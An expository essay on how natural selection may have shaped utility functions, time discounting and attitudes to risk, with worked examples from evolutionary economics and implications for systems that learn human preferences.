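The same reasoning may explain temptation. Ancestral hunters could probably judge the dangers of a particular hunt fairly well, but not the risk of famine, which could follow generations of plenty. Their judgement therefore deserved more weight in deciding whether to hunt than in deciding whether to eat a steak in front of them. A single utility for steak can't give their judgement different weight in the two decisions, but moderate pleasure in eating combined with discomfort at leaving a visible steak uneaten can. This would explain why people put the cashews away before dinner but eat them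 if the bowl stays on the table. A Bradley-Terry model of such a person would need separate scores for having no cashews in sight and for resisting a full bowl, because a single score for "no cashews" would misrepresent their preferences.

### Combining inherited and acquired information

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, utility only reduces the damage from poor judgement. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) model an individual who reasons correctly from local information but lacks the information that selection has accumulated. They find conditions under which utility leads to the best choice possible given both kinds of information. Under these conditions, they prove that the best choice follows from a utility function equal to fitness plus a second term, which depends on the action and the accumulated information, whereas fitness alone almost never leads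 to it.

Suppose a person decides how much food to store, and fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount, which nobody can observe. Ancestral experience points to 10 units and the person's own observations to 4. If the ancestral information is three times as precise, it deserves a weight w of 0.75, so the best choice is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5. A person who cared only about fitness would store 4. The following utility function leads them to store 8.5:

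utility = fitness − [w / (1 − w)] × (amount stored − 10)²

The person never learns the number 10 as a fact but feels uneasy with a small store. By their own estimate, storing 8.5 units instead of 4 leaves them with fewer offspring, but they store 8.5 anyway. So the utility they get from one more unit differs from what it adds to fitness.

Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of precision with a hike across Baffin Island in Arctic Canada. Rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many of them, but hikers worry more about polar bears. A strong inherited fear of bears serves people well because they rarely have a good reason to approach one, whereas they often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave more to their judgement. Rayo and Robson also give an example in which effort feels different between tasks although it reduces fitness equally. They suggest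 that a ten-kilometre walk may feel like less effort with a magnificent view than on the way to work.

An evolved utility function therefore differs from fitness by more than a scale factor. The two coincided in the foraging model only because the individual had no beliefs about how food affects offspring. Once individuals understand part of the connection, two actions that contribute equally to fitness can have very different utilities. A researcher who wanted to use evolution to predict how much people value steak would need to know how steak affected ancestral reproduction, how well ancestral people understood this effect, and how reliable their other information was. All of this is much harder to reconstruct than the effect on reproduction alone, which makes precise priors about particular goods difficult to justify.

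### Utility in the brain

If natural selection delegates choices to individuals by giving them wants, something in each individual must embody those wants. Robson and Robalino call this substantive utility, the brain activity that drives choices. Representational utility is only an economist's description of those choices, so it can't guide a forager.

The main evidence they give for substantive utility comes from two monkeys. Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, first measured the monkeys' utility from choices alone. Each monkey chose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts, and the researchers adjusted the guaranteed amount until the monkey had no preference. On one day, a monkey valued a guaranteed 0.76 millilitres the same as a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres. If 0.1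 has a utility of 0 and 1.2 a utility of 1, then 0.76 has a utility of 0.5. The researchers then used 0.76 as an outcome in new gambles to find more points on the utility curve. The curve grew steeper over small amounts and flatter over large ones, and it accurately predicted how the monkeys valued 12 other gambles.

The researchers then recorded 83 dopamine neurons, cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. The monkeys received three gambles without having to choose, and in each the larger outcome exceeded the average by 0.15 millilitres. The neurons responded much more strongly in the middle gamble, where the utility curve was steepest. If they had tracked the amount of juice, they would have responded equally to all three. When juice arrived without warning, the responses of another 37 neurons closely followed each monkey's utility curve, with correlations of 0.94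 and 0.97. The later article *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* likewise argues that useful reward signals should reflect subjective value, because the benefits of a reward depend on who receives it.

This is strong evidence that the monkeys' brains contained a quantity with the same shape as the utility inferred from their choices. It is weaker evidence that this quantity drove the choices, because the monkeys weren't making any during the recordings. A simulated learner trained on the neural responses came to value gambles as the monkeys did, so the signal could in principle teach preferences. But Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether utility originates in dopamine neurons. The combined responses to disappointing outcomes also showed no significant relation to utility.

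Studies of people with brain damage provide more direct evidence about causes. Robson describes a 1997 experiment in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and were profitable on average, while the other two gave larger gains but occasional huge losses. Healthy participants began to favour the profitable decks before they could explain why, and their skin showed signs of a negative emotional reaction to the other two. People with damage to a region of the frontal lobes lacked this reaction and continued to choose the losing decks even after they understood why those decks were worse.

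It is less certain that utility is also hedonic, meaning felt as pleasure. Some neuroscientists argue that dopamine reflects wanting something, and current research associates pleasure with opioid receptors in a few small areas of the brain. In one study that Robson and Robalino cite, the body's own opioids surged after a meal whether or not it tasted good. If wanting and enjoyment depend on different systems, a learner that infers rewards from choices may learn what people want but not what they enjoy.

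### The best reward for a limited agent

Researchers in reinforcement learning have reached a similar conclusion about artificial agents. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the optimal reward problem. A designer has an objective, which they call fitness, and an agent that learns from whatever reward function the designer gives it. The optimal reward function is the one for which

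average fitness over the agent's lifetime, across the environments it may face, is highest

The utility function that natural selection builds need not be the fitness function itself. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only when it got there. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. A bird rewarded only for eating averaged 1.1 worms. It got stuck because it planned as if worms would be where it had found them before. A bird that moved at random averaged 60.5. A bird with the best reward function, which gave a small weight to eating and a much larger one to actions the bird had not taken recently, averaged 408.7.

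In another experiment, boxes contained food only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 reward functions encouraged the agent to open boxes even while they were empty, so it was ready when the food appeared. Singh and colleagues suggest that curiosity and play are rewarding to animals for similar reasons.

The advantage of a separate reward depends on the agent's limitations. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, let the bird see the worms but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. When it could plan eight or more steps ahead, rewarding only eating worked as well as any other reward. When it couldn't plan, it moved randomly whatever its reward. Between these extremes, a reward for novelty helped greatly. This agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels's result that an agent with perfect understanding would need utility only for descendants.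 The experiments don't show that selection produced human curiosity in this way, because the researchers limited the reward functions to features they expected to help.

The comparison with a designer could mislead someone building a reward learner. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) deals with designers who make mistakes when writing a reward function. The system tries to infer what the designer really wanted, using the written function as evidence. A system that treated human wants the same way, as a flawed version of nature's objective, would end up pursuing fitness, which is the mistake Armstrong and Mindermann warned against. The delegation account gives no reason to make this mistake, because it holds that only the person has wants, not nature.

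### How closely fitness and utility are connected

Some economists and philosophers treat fitness and utility as nearly the same quantity and apply results about one to the other. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, argues that this works only in special cases. He accepts that the two often rank options in the same order, because animals that prefer what is good for them tend to leave more descendants. But in a species with culture, a harmful preference can spread because it is popular.

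Schulz's main objection is that utility, unlike fitness, can't always be compared before and after a change. Prairie dogs that dig tunnels protect themselves from extreme temperatures, and a biologist can compare their fitness with and without tunnels because both are expected numbers of offspring. But suppose a person who wants a new car comes to prefer keeping the old car and the savings. Expected utility theory can't be used to tell whether this person is as satisfied as they would have been with the new car, because its zero points and units are arbitrary, so the numbers from before and after the change have no common scale. He adds that selection proceeds by small improvements and can stop short of the best possible trait, whereas an ideally rational person picks the best option available.

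The delegation models treat the utility function as a trait that selection shapes, without assuming that it is the same as fitness. The models of partly informed individuals imply that the two differ. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, fitness has a single peak, so an animal population can reach it through small improvements, such as coming to like steak a little more or a little less.

The problem of comparison is harder to solve. Schulz allows that a physiological quantity could provide a common scale, and substantive utility might be one. But Stauffer and colleagues did not average the results from their two monkeys, because they saw no common reference points for comparing the animals' utilities. Firing rates might work better for comparing one individual at different times. The monkey experiment did not test this, since each animal's preferences stayed fairly stable. If a person's utility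 shifts with circumstances, a reward learner can observe how the person ranks options before and after the change, but it can't tell from those choices alone when the person was better off.

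## Selection and the discounting of the future

Natural selection acts on the timing of births as well as their number. A type that has its children early can outgrow a type that has more children later. Biologists and economists have used this fact to derive how much weight people should give to the future. The derivations yield discount rates in percent per year, which researchers can compare with those of living people. They also bear on whether steep discounting reflects what people value or only what they expect to happen.

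### Trading early births for later ones

Robson and Robalino start from a large population that reproduces without sex, in which individuals can have offspring at ages 1, 2 and 3. The Euler-Lotka equation gives the population's long-run growth:

1 = S₀x₁/λ + S₀S₁x₂/λ² + S₀S₁S₂x₃/λ³

x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the expected numbers of offspring at ages 1, 2 and 3. S₀ is the probability of surviving from birth to age 1, S₁ from age 1 to age 2, and S₂ from age 2 to age 3. The product S₀S₁x₂ is the number of offspring a newborn can expect to have at age 2, allowing for the chance of dying first. The growth factor λ is the number by which the population multiplies each period, so 1.02 means growth of 2 percent. Later births are divided by a higher power of λ because one more individual is a smaller share of a population that has grown in the meantime. Only one positive value of λ makes the terms add up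 to 1, and the population eventually grows by that factor whatever mix of ages it starts with.

Now suppose that a mutation moves births from age 1 to age 2. Each birth given up at age 1 takes S₀/λ from the sum, and each extra birth at age 2 adds S₀S₁/λ². The type grows as fast as before only if the two changes cancel, which requires

extra births at the later age for each birth given up = λ/S₁

The same holds for any two adjacent ages, with the probability of surviving from one to the other in place of S₁. If half of all individuals survive each period and the population is constant, a birth now is worth two births next period. If the population doubles every period, it is worth four. Taking logarithms turns the ratio into a discount rate:

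discount rate = ln λ − ln S = population growth rate + mortality rate

In 1930, the geneticist Ronald Fisher compared population growth to compound interest and the birth of a child to the loan of a life, more than fifty years before economists took up the idea (Collins, 2013, *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*).

Most of people's choices are about things other than births, so Robson and Robalino let the number of births at each age depend on consumption at that age, with diminishing returns. The consumption plan that makes the type grow fastest then maximizes a sum of separate terms, one for each age, discounted by growth and mortality. Economists' standard model has the same form, but economists usually assume both the separate terms and the constant discount rate.

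Foragers could hardly save or borrow, but Robson and Robalino argue that selection could still have acted on their patience because they moved huge amounts of food between ages. Hunter-gatherers ate far more than they produced for many years as children, then produced more than they ate as adults. Privately owned tools such as bows and arrows also let individuals shift a little consumption from one time to another.

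### Why mortality alone seems too low

The long-run growth rate of the human population must have been almost exactly zero, because growth of only 0.01 percent a year over 1.8 million years would have multiplied the population by about 10⁷⁸. With no growth, mortality is the only reason left to discount the future.

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates, based on present-day hunter-gatherers, that ancestral mortality rose from 1 percent a year at age ten to 4 percent at age sixty. On these estimates, a typical adult would discount the future at about 2 percent a year. At that rate, 120 dollars in a year is worth almost 118 dollars today, so someone choosing between that and 100 dollars now should wait. Robson and Samuelson compare this rate with estimates of people's actual rates that run as high as 12 to 20 percent.

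### A mother's investment in her daughter

Sexual reproduction supplies another possible reason to discount. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, considers a mother who gives something up now so that her daughter will benefit when the daughter reaches the mother's present age. At that age the two have the same reproductive value, meaning the same expected number of future offspring after discounting for population growth. But the daughter carries any particular rare gene of her mother's with a probability of only one half. A gene that makes mothers invest in this way therefore holds its own only if the benefit doubles over a generation, and grows by enough to offset population growth as well. If T is the length of a generation in years,

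annual return required = (ln 2)/T + population growth rate

The required return is 2.4 percent a year with no population growth and a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906. Rogers argues that in a market economy the long-term interest rate after inflation should settle near this figure, because people with evolved preferences would otherwise increase or reduce their saving until it did.

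He then drops the assumption that the investor knows who will benefit. The benefit now goes to whoever can make the best evolutionary use of it, either the investor herself or a living relative. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculates that a 20-year-old woman should discount future benefits at 5.9 percent a year over the first five years and at 0.7 percent between the ages of 35 and 40. A benefit that arrives when she is 40 should count for about 53 percent as much as an immediate one. The early rate is high because her own reproductive value is declining, and the rates for very long delays return to about 2 percent. Changing life expectancy from 20 to 80 years hardly alters these results, since a constant population with more deaths must also have more births.

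Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment with the same title as Rogers's article, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, accept his biological approach but reject his figure of 2 percent. They point out that a mother of 20 and a mother of 30 can both save for a newborn daughter, who would receive the savings when she reaches her mother's current age. The younger mother would need a return of 3.5 percent a year over 20 years and the older one 2.3 percent over 30, and one market interest rate can't equal both. At most ages, then, mothers would either make no such transfer or want to make a larger one, and the interest rate would not have to match Rogers's formula.

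Robson and Szentes build an example in which parents do save for their offspring, but the offspring use the savings at a younger age than the parents were when they saved. The return that makes saving worthwhile then depends on the factor of one half and on how much food improves survival at each age. Rogers's measure of reproductive value also treats all offspring as alike, although some inherit more than others, and in the example it leads to too little saving. Finally, Rogers leaves out the chance that the daughter dies before the benefit arrives. After these objections, the factor of one half is still one influence on patience between generations, but there is no longer a reason to expect any particular interest rate.

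### Disasters that strike everyone

Robson and Samuelson look for the missing impatience in the way ancestral people died. A hard winter or an epidemic raises everyone's risk of death at once. Suppose that each year births first multiply the population by λ₀, the growth factor it would have if nobody died, and that a share S of people of every age then survives. S varies from year to year. Over a long period,

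population growth rate = ln λ₀ + the average of ln S

The timing of births affects only λ₀, because a disaster removes the same share of every age group and of every type. Selection therefore favours discounting at the rate ln λ₀. If the population is constant in the long run, this rate equals the average of −ln S, which is higher than average mortality because the logarithm gives extra weight to catastrophic years.

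Robson and Robalino put numbers to this with data on the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived as hunter-gatherers into the twentieth century. Women in their prime had about 0.15 daughters a year. If women reproduce from age 15 to age 45 and nobody dies before then, the growth factor solves

1 = the sum of 0.15/λ₀^a over every age a from 15 to 45

The solution is about 1.057, so the discount rate is about 5.5 percent. Ordinary deaths of 2 percent a year would still leave the population growing by 3.5 percent, and rare catastrophes would have to cancel that growth:

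| Yearly chance of a catastrophe | Share who survive it | Average yearly chance of dying | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 4.4% | About 0 |
| 1% | 3% | 2.9% | About 0 |

The discount rate is 5.5 percent in every row. A population that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles in 20 years, and a disaster that kills half of it about every 20 years returns it to its original size. During the good years, anyone who postpones a birth falls behind the growing population, and the disaster doesn't help them catch up.

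Present-day hunter-gatherer populations often grow by more than 2 percent a year, which fits this saw-tooth pattern of growth and collapse. Frequent smaller disasters are a more plausible source of the extra impatience than the more extreme catastrophes. Robson and Robalino suggest that extreme events with a yearly probability of 1 percent could have escaped notice in the geological record, and they cite genetic evidence that the ancestral population fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. But at that probability, such events would have struck some 18,000 times in 1.8 million years, and two in quick succession would have reduced 100,000 people to about 90. A single known collapse, after which the population stayed low for about 100,000 years, is weak evidence that they happened so often.

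The 5.5 percent figure also depends on treating children's deaths like those of adults. If another quarter of all newborns died in childhood from causes that didn't affect adults, the same equation would give about 4.4 percent.

### Impatience as a belief about risk

In all these models, an individual who prefers the later of two rewards goes on preferring it as both come closer, even when the discount rate isn't constant. Robson and Samuelson show that disasters which affect some ages more than others can make the rate fall with age, although a different pattern of infant deaths makes it rise. Rogers's rates also vary with age. The preference doesn't change because the individual applies the same rate to the year between ages 40 and 41 whether choosing at 20 or at 39.

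Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward by 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay, not the person's age. If k is 0.25 per year, 120 dollars in a year is worth 96 dollars today, so the person takes 100 dollars now. The same person prefers 120 dollars in eleven years to 100 dollars in ten, because the present values are 32 and 28.6 dollars. Many experiments have found this pattern, but it does not establish whether the person would change their mind ten years later. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, observes that all the experiments he knew of had asked people to make both choices on a single date, and that researchers mostly assumed people would later reverse their choice.

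In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that the hyperbolic curve can come from ordinary caution. Suppose that a promised reward may vanish, and that the risk per year, called the hazard rate h, is constant. The reward is still there after t years with probability e^(−ht), and a person who knew h would discount exponentially. Now suppose that the person doesn't know h and considers higher values less likely, according to an exponential prior with mean k. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, give the resulting formula. The person averages e^(−ht) over all possible values of h:

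weight = ∫ (1/k)e^(−h/k) × e^(−ht) dh = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

The weight on a reward falls more slowly at long delays because a reward that lasts ten years probably faced a low hazard. If the hazard is high, the reward will be gone long before then, so the choice between ten years and eleven won't matter.

This person has no reason to change their mind. If the reward is still there after s years, Bayes' rule lowers the expected hazard from k to k/(1 + ks). After ten years, the expected hazard has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.07. The person now values 120 dollars in a year at 112 dollars, so they still prefer it to 100 dollars now. The ratio of 112 to 100 is the same as the original ratio of 32 to 28.6.

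Halevy proves more generally that a person who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule sticks to their plans, whatever the pattern of risk, if and only if their pure time preference is exponential. A person with this time preference looks more impatient about short delays than long ones if and only if the hazard falls over time. Mortality could produce this pattern even though the risk of death rises with age after childhood. People who don't know how frail they are learn from each year they survive that they are probably robust, and Halevy shows that this can outweigh the effect of ageing.

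A hyperbolic discount curve measured on one date can therefore reflect a person's belief about whether rewards will arrive, even if the person does not dislike waiting. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* makes explicit the assumption in Sozou's account that a delayed reward is worth its amount multiplied by the probability the person gives to receiving it. Story and colleagues report evidence that this probability falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people who think it falls faster also discount more steeply. The correlation supports the idea that distrust contributes to discounting, but does not show that it accounts for all of it.

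Story and colleagues also derive the same curve from what one gives up by waiting. If money earns simple interest at a rate k, a sum grows by a factor of 1 + kt over t years, so a payment t years away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its amount today. An animal that tries to get the most food per minute also discounts hyperbolically, because while it waits for one meal it can't look for others. A reward learner can't tell from the shape of the curve which of these explanations is correct, but the right response depends on it. A savings system could guarantee the payment to someone who doubts it will arrive, but the guarantee would make no difference to someone who simply hates to wait.

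### When changing one's mind pays

People sometimes reverse their choices, as when they resolve in January to save for Christmas but spend the money on a summer holiday. In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin attribute such reversals to uncertainty about when a reward will arrive, whereas Sozou attributes them to uncertainty about whether it will arrive at all.

They imagine a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later. Either crop may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat the fruit first. If V is the number of calories, T the likely date of ripening, q the probability per day of ripening before that date, and r the rate at which crows arrive, then watching a bush is worth

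V × [∫ q e^(−rt) dt from 0 to T + (1 − qT) e^(−rT)]

The integral covers early ripening and the other term covers ripening on the likely date. With q at 0.05 and r at 0.1 per day, the values work out as follows:

| | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | 100 | 140 |
| Likely date of ripening | Day 5 | Day 10 |
| Expected value on day 0 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Expected value on day 4, if nothing has ripened | 90.8 | 87.5 |

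The blackbird should begin at the blackberry bush, partly because the blackberries have a 50 percent chance of ripening early. By day 4 they haven't ripened, and much of that chance has passed. The raspberries are also less likely to ripen early than they were at the start, but they are due the next day anyway, so the bird should switch to them. Dasgupta and Maskin prove that, under fairly broad conditions on the timing, the switch can only be from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

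Switching is a mistake when the dates are certain, as in a laboratory where food arrives exactly on schedule. Dasgupta and Maskin explain the mistake by assuming that an animal can judge the size of a reward and its likely date, but not the chance that it will come early. On this account, selection gives the animal an urge to switch that suits the average case. In experiments with fixed schedules, pigeons that often switched to the smaller reward learned to peck a key that prevented them from switching. People do something similar when they put their Christmas savings in an account that they can't draw on until December.

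Dasgupta and Maskin also argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of these reversals, because a reward that has lasted so far looks safer, so the person should become more patient. In the calculation with 100 and 120 dollars, the person's preference stayed the same because they had already allowed for what they would learn. Either way, the unknown hazard cannot explain the broken Christmas resolution.

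Robson and Samuelson object to both accounts for a different reason. They prefer to keep a person's preferences separate from the risks attached to the options, and they see no need to assume that selection built the risks of ancestral food supplies into taste. If impatience is a belief about risk, it should fade when the person learns that a reward is safe. But if selection turned the risk into an urge, the impatience will persist after the risk is gone, and the person may want help resisting it. A reward learner could better distinguish these cases by watching the same person choose again as the date approaches, or by offering them a way to commit themselves.

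In *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, Netzer (2009) proposes another source of such conflicts besides unreliable rewards. In the model, pleasure is most sensitive where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful, and this sets short-run interests against long-run ones.

### Private and collective patience

People also make decisions about the future together, for instance when they vote on roads or climate policy. In *A Biological Theory of Social Discounting* (2014), Robson and Szentes model a society that passes on private capital, which individuals save, and public capital, which results from collective decisions. They assume that private saving evolved through competition between individuals and collective saving through competition between groups. In equilibrium, private capital has to return at least 2 to 3 percentage points a year more than public capital,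 so people are more patient when they choose together than when they choose alone. The gap is close to a factor of two per generation, which is 2.3 percent a year for a 30-year generation and 2.8 percent for a 25-year one.

The result assumes that selection between groups shaped collective choices, and biologists have long disputed how strong such selection was in human evolution. If the theory is right, one person can have different discount rates for private and collective choices, and a learner that inferred patience from bank records would misjudge what the same person wanted from a pension system or a flood barrier. The theory would still only describe how people choose, so it neither supports nor undermines the philosophical argument in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate policy for using a rate near zero in public decisions.

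### Predicted and measured rates

The demographic models predict discount rates of between 2 and about 5.5 percent a year. Robson and Robalino consider 5 percent high enough to account for most estimates from outside the laboratory, including the moderate values that the economist William Nordhaus used in his work on global warming. This overstates how well the theory fits if the estimates of 12 to 20 percent that Robson and Samuelson cite are right. Careful laboratory experiments also often produce rates well above 5 percent.

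Robson and Robalino doubt that the laboratory rates carry over to ordinary life, and suggest that these rates partly reflect the difficulty of working out what the options are worth. Choices between sums of money also reflect interest rates and debts as much as patience, as Cohen and colleagues argued. The models concern the discounting of utility, not money. A person who expects to be richer next year gets less from an extra dollar then, and so will ask for a higher return in money even if they value next year's utility as much as this year's.

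The evidence supports some predictions about age better than others. Rogers expects young adults to discount most steeply, older adults less and children under about 13 least of all. In *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) similarly find that the young may seem too impatient and the old too patient in a model with transfers to offspring. Story and colleagues report that measured discounting falls across the lifespan, which agrees with both models about adults but not with Rogers about children. Robson and Samuelson expect children to be impatient because their mortality is high. They expect impatience to rise again in old age for the same reason, unless helping younger relatives gives the old a continuing stake in the future.

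Selection may not have fixed one discount rate for everyone. Robson and Robalino show that when conditions change rarely and individuals can detect the change, a type that adjusts its patience outgrows any type that can't. Robson and Samuelson mention a Chicago study in which women in neighbourhoods with higher mortality had children earlier. Adjustable patience would predict this pattern, but poverty could also produce it. A prior based on these models should therefore allow the discount rate to vary with a person's age and circumstances.

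Even the highest predicted rate, 5.5 percent, does not explain why someone would take 100 dollars today over 120 dollars in a year, because at that rate the later payment is worth about 114 dollars now. A learner whose prior is based on the demographic models would give more weight to explanations such as debt, an urgent need for cash, doubt about the payment or a passing urge than to a lasting indifference to the future.

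## Selection and attitudes to risk

Evolutionary models distinguish idiosyncratic risk, whose outcomes are drawn separately for each individual, from aggregate risk, whose outcome the whole population shares. A disaster that strikes everyone at once slows a population's long-run growth more than the same average number of separate deaths, so the type of risk affects which gambles people should have evolved to accept.

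### Separate and shared luck

Suppose that members of a type average 0.5 offspring in bad conditions and 1.6 in good ones, and that the two conditions are equally likely. If the type is numerous and each member's conditions are independent of the others', about half the members face good conditions in every generation. The type then multiplies by (0.5 + 1.6)/2 = 1.05, growing by 5 percent a generation. If all members face the same conditions, the type instead multiplies by 0.5 in bad generations and by 1.6 in good ones. After one bad generation and one good one, it is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of its original size. This is equivalent to multiplying by √0.8, or about 0.894, each generation, a decline of about 11 percent.

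Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, derive the general rules:

growth rate with separate risk = ln (average number of offspring)

growth rate with shared risk = the average of ln (number of offspring)

Luck that affects individuals separately averages out within each generation, but luck they all share averages out only over many generations. Growth factors multiply across generations, so long-run growth under shared luck depends on the average of their logarithms. Because the logarithm rises more and more slowly, the same gamble never produces a higher long-run growth rate when luck is shared than when it is separate.

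The expected size of the type after 100 generations is the same in both cases, about 130 times its original size. But with shared risk, this average comes from rare, enormous successes. The type ends up larger than it started only if at least 60 of the 100 generations are good, which happens about 3 percent of the time. With 50 good generations, a million individuals shrink to about 14.

*Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) describes the usual laboratory test as a choice between a sure payoff and a gamble with the same average, and notes that the two yield the same in the long run if people keep repeating the choice. This is true when individuals gamble separately or when winnings add up over a lifetime, but not when individuals share the outcome of a gamble over their number of offspring.

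### From offspring to food

As in the models of discounting, the expected number of offspring, u(c), depends on consumption, c. When risks are separate, the fastest-growing type chooses the gamble with the highest average u(c), so its members maximize expected utility with u as the utility function. If each extra unit of food adds fewer offspring than the last, u flattens and they avoid risk. When risks are shared, the fastest-growing type instead maximizes the average of ln u(c), which makes its members more cautious. Economists measure caution by the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which is −u″/u′ when risks are separate. Robson and Samuelson show that shared risks add u′/u to it.

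Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, considers an animal that can have 5 units of food for certain or a gamble between 9 units and 1, with equal odds. The sure amount of food that would be as good as the gamble depends on both the link to offspring and the kind of risk:

| Number of offspring is proportional to | Separate risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 3 |
| The square root of food | 4 | 3 |

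In the second row, the gamble yields either 3 offspring or 1. The average is 2, the same as 4 units of food would yield. When the risk is shared, the animal should value the gamble at √(9 × 1) = 3 units of food in both rows.

Okasha connects this to an old dispute in economics. In expected utility theory, being averse to risk and getting less utility from each extra dollar are the same thing. The French economist Maurice Allais argued in 1952 that they are two different reasons for caution. The philosopher Bengt Hansson later gave the example of a professional gambler who doesn't fear risk, but prefers one copy of a book to a coin toss for three copies or none because he has no use for a second copy. Okasha argues that evolution produces both kinds of caution, because diminishing returns from food reduce the average number of offspring from a gamble, and when risk is shared, variation in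 that number is itself a disadvantage.

Most real risks are partly shared across a population and partly separate for each individual. A hard winter affects everyone, but a predator may catch one forager and miss the next. John Gillespie's approximate formulas, which Okasha cites, subtract half the variance in offspring from the average when risk is fully shared, and the variance divided by the population size when it is fully separate. For the gamble between 0.5 and 1.6 offspring, the variance is about 0.30. If the risk is fully shared, the penalty is 0.15, which gives a growth factor of 0.90, close to the exact 0.894. If it is fully separate, the penalty is only 0.01 even in a population of 30.

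### Preferences that depend on other people

In 1996 Arthur Robson showed that selection can favour preferences that violate expected utility theory. In his example, as Okasha recounts it, gamble A uses one coin toss to decide whether everyone has 9 offspring or everyone has 1. In gamble B, each individual tosses a separate coin and has 8.5 offspring or 1. Someone who cares only about their own offspring should choose A, because the odds are the same and the better outcome is 9 rather than 8.5. But a type that chooses A grows by a factor of 3 per generation and a type that chooses B by 4.75, so selection favours B. No expected utility function that rises with the number of a person's own offspring can produce this choice.

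A utility equal to the number of offspring would lead to the best choices if all risks were independent across people, and the logarithm of that number would do so if all risks were shared. The best choices conflict with expected utility because people face both kinds of risk and can't tell which kind they face from the odds of their own outcomes alone.

Another example shows how a person's best choice can depend on what others do. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) compares a safe option that yields 1 offspring with a gamble that yields either 4 or 0.25 for everyone who takes it, with equal odds. If everyone makes the same choice, the population doesn't grow in the long run, because the gamble's long-run growth factor, √(4 × 0.25), is also 1. If half of the population gambles, the average number of offspring is 2.5 in good generations and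 0.625 in bad ones, so the population grows in the long run by a factor of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per generation.

Philip Curry showed in 2001 that individuals make the best choices if each maximizes the expected value of

own offspring / average offspring in the population

When half of the population gambles, a gambler has 4/2.5 = 1.6 times the average number of offspring in good generations and 0.25/0.625 = 0.4 times the average in bad ones. These ratios average 1. Those who play safe have the same two ratios in reverse, so nobody gains by switching. But a lone person playing safe among gamblers would average 2.125 times as many offspring as the others, as would a lone gambler among people playing safe.

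With this utility, an extra child counts for more when other people have few. A person should therefore dislike having the same good or bad luck as everyone else, even if their own odds stay the same. Expected utility theory applies again because each outcome now includes what happens to others. Okasha doubts that selection could easily produce such a preference, since few animals can track the average number of offspring in their population. Selection may instead have produced creatures that want food and sex in absolute amounts, and that sometimes violate expected utility theory as a result.

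John McNamara found an equivalent description in 1995, in which an individual cares only about its own offspring and still chooses correctly because it exaggerates the probability of generations that are bad for everyone. In Heller and Nehama's example, it would have to give the bad generation a probability of 80 percent instead of 50. The gamble would then seem to yield 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 offspring on average, the same as the safe option. A reward learner that observed only choices couldn't distinguish this pessimist from someone who knew the true odds and cared about relative success. It would need separate evidence about beliefs, such as people's stated estimates of how likely each outcome was.

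### Why people should differ

In Heller and Nehama's example, the population grows fastest when half its members gamble and half play safe. Each individual could toss a coin to decide, but an expected utility maximizer never strictly prefers the toss to both options. Heller and Nehama show that a population of expected utility maximizers can grow just as fast if its members differ in how much they dislike shared risk.

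In the best mixture, the boldest individuals value a shared gamble at its ordinary average, 2.125 offspring in the example. The most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, 1/(0.5/4 + 0.5/0.25), or about 0.47. Nobody should gamble if the safe option yields 2.125 offspring or more, and everybody should if it yields 0.47 or less. Between these values, more individuals gamble as the safe option gets worse.

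The exact distribution of attitudes is complicated, but a simple one comes close. Each individual has the utility function

utility = (y^(1−ρ) − 1)/(1 − ρ), or ln y if ρ = 1

where y is the number of offspring and ρ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The values of ρ are spread evenly from 0, which is indifference to risk, to 2. In the example, people with ρ below 1 gamble, and they make up exactly half of the population. In another of Heller and Nehama's cases, the safe option yields 2 offspring and the shared gamble yields 1 or 5. Ideally two thirds of the population should gamble, and with the even spread about 67 percent do.

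This suggests that a reward learner's prior should allow people to differ widely in their attitudes to shared risk. But the range from 0 to 2 applies to gambles over offspring. If offspring increase with the square root of resources, the same people have coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 for shared gambles over resources. They all have a coefficient of 0.5 for separate gambles over resources, because nothing in the model makes people differ in their attitudes to separate risks.

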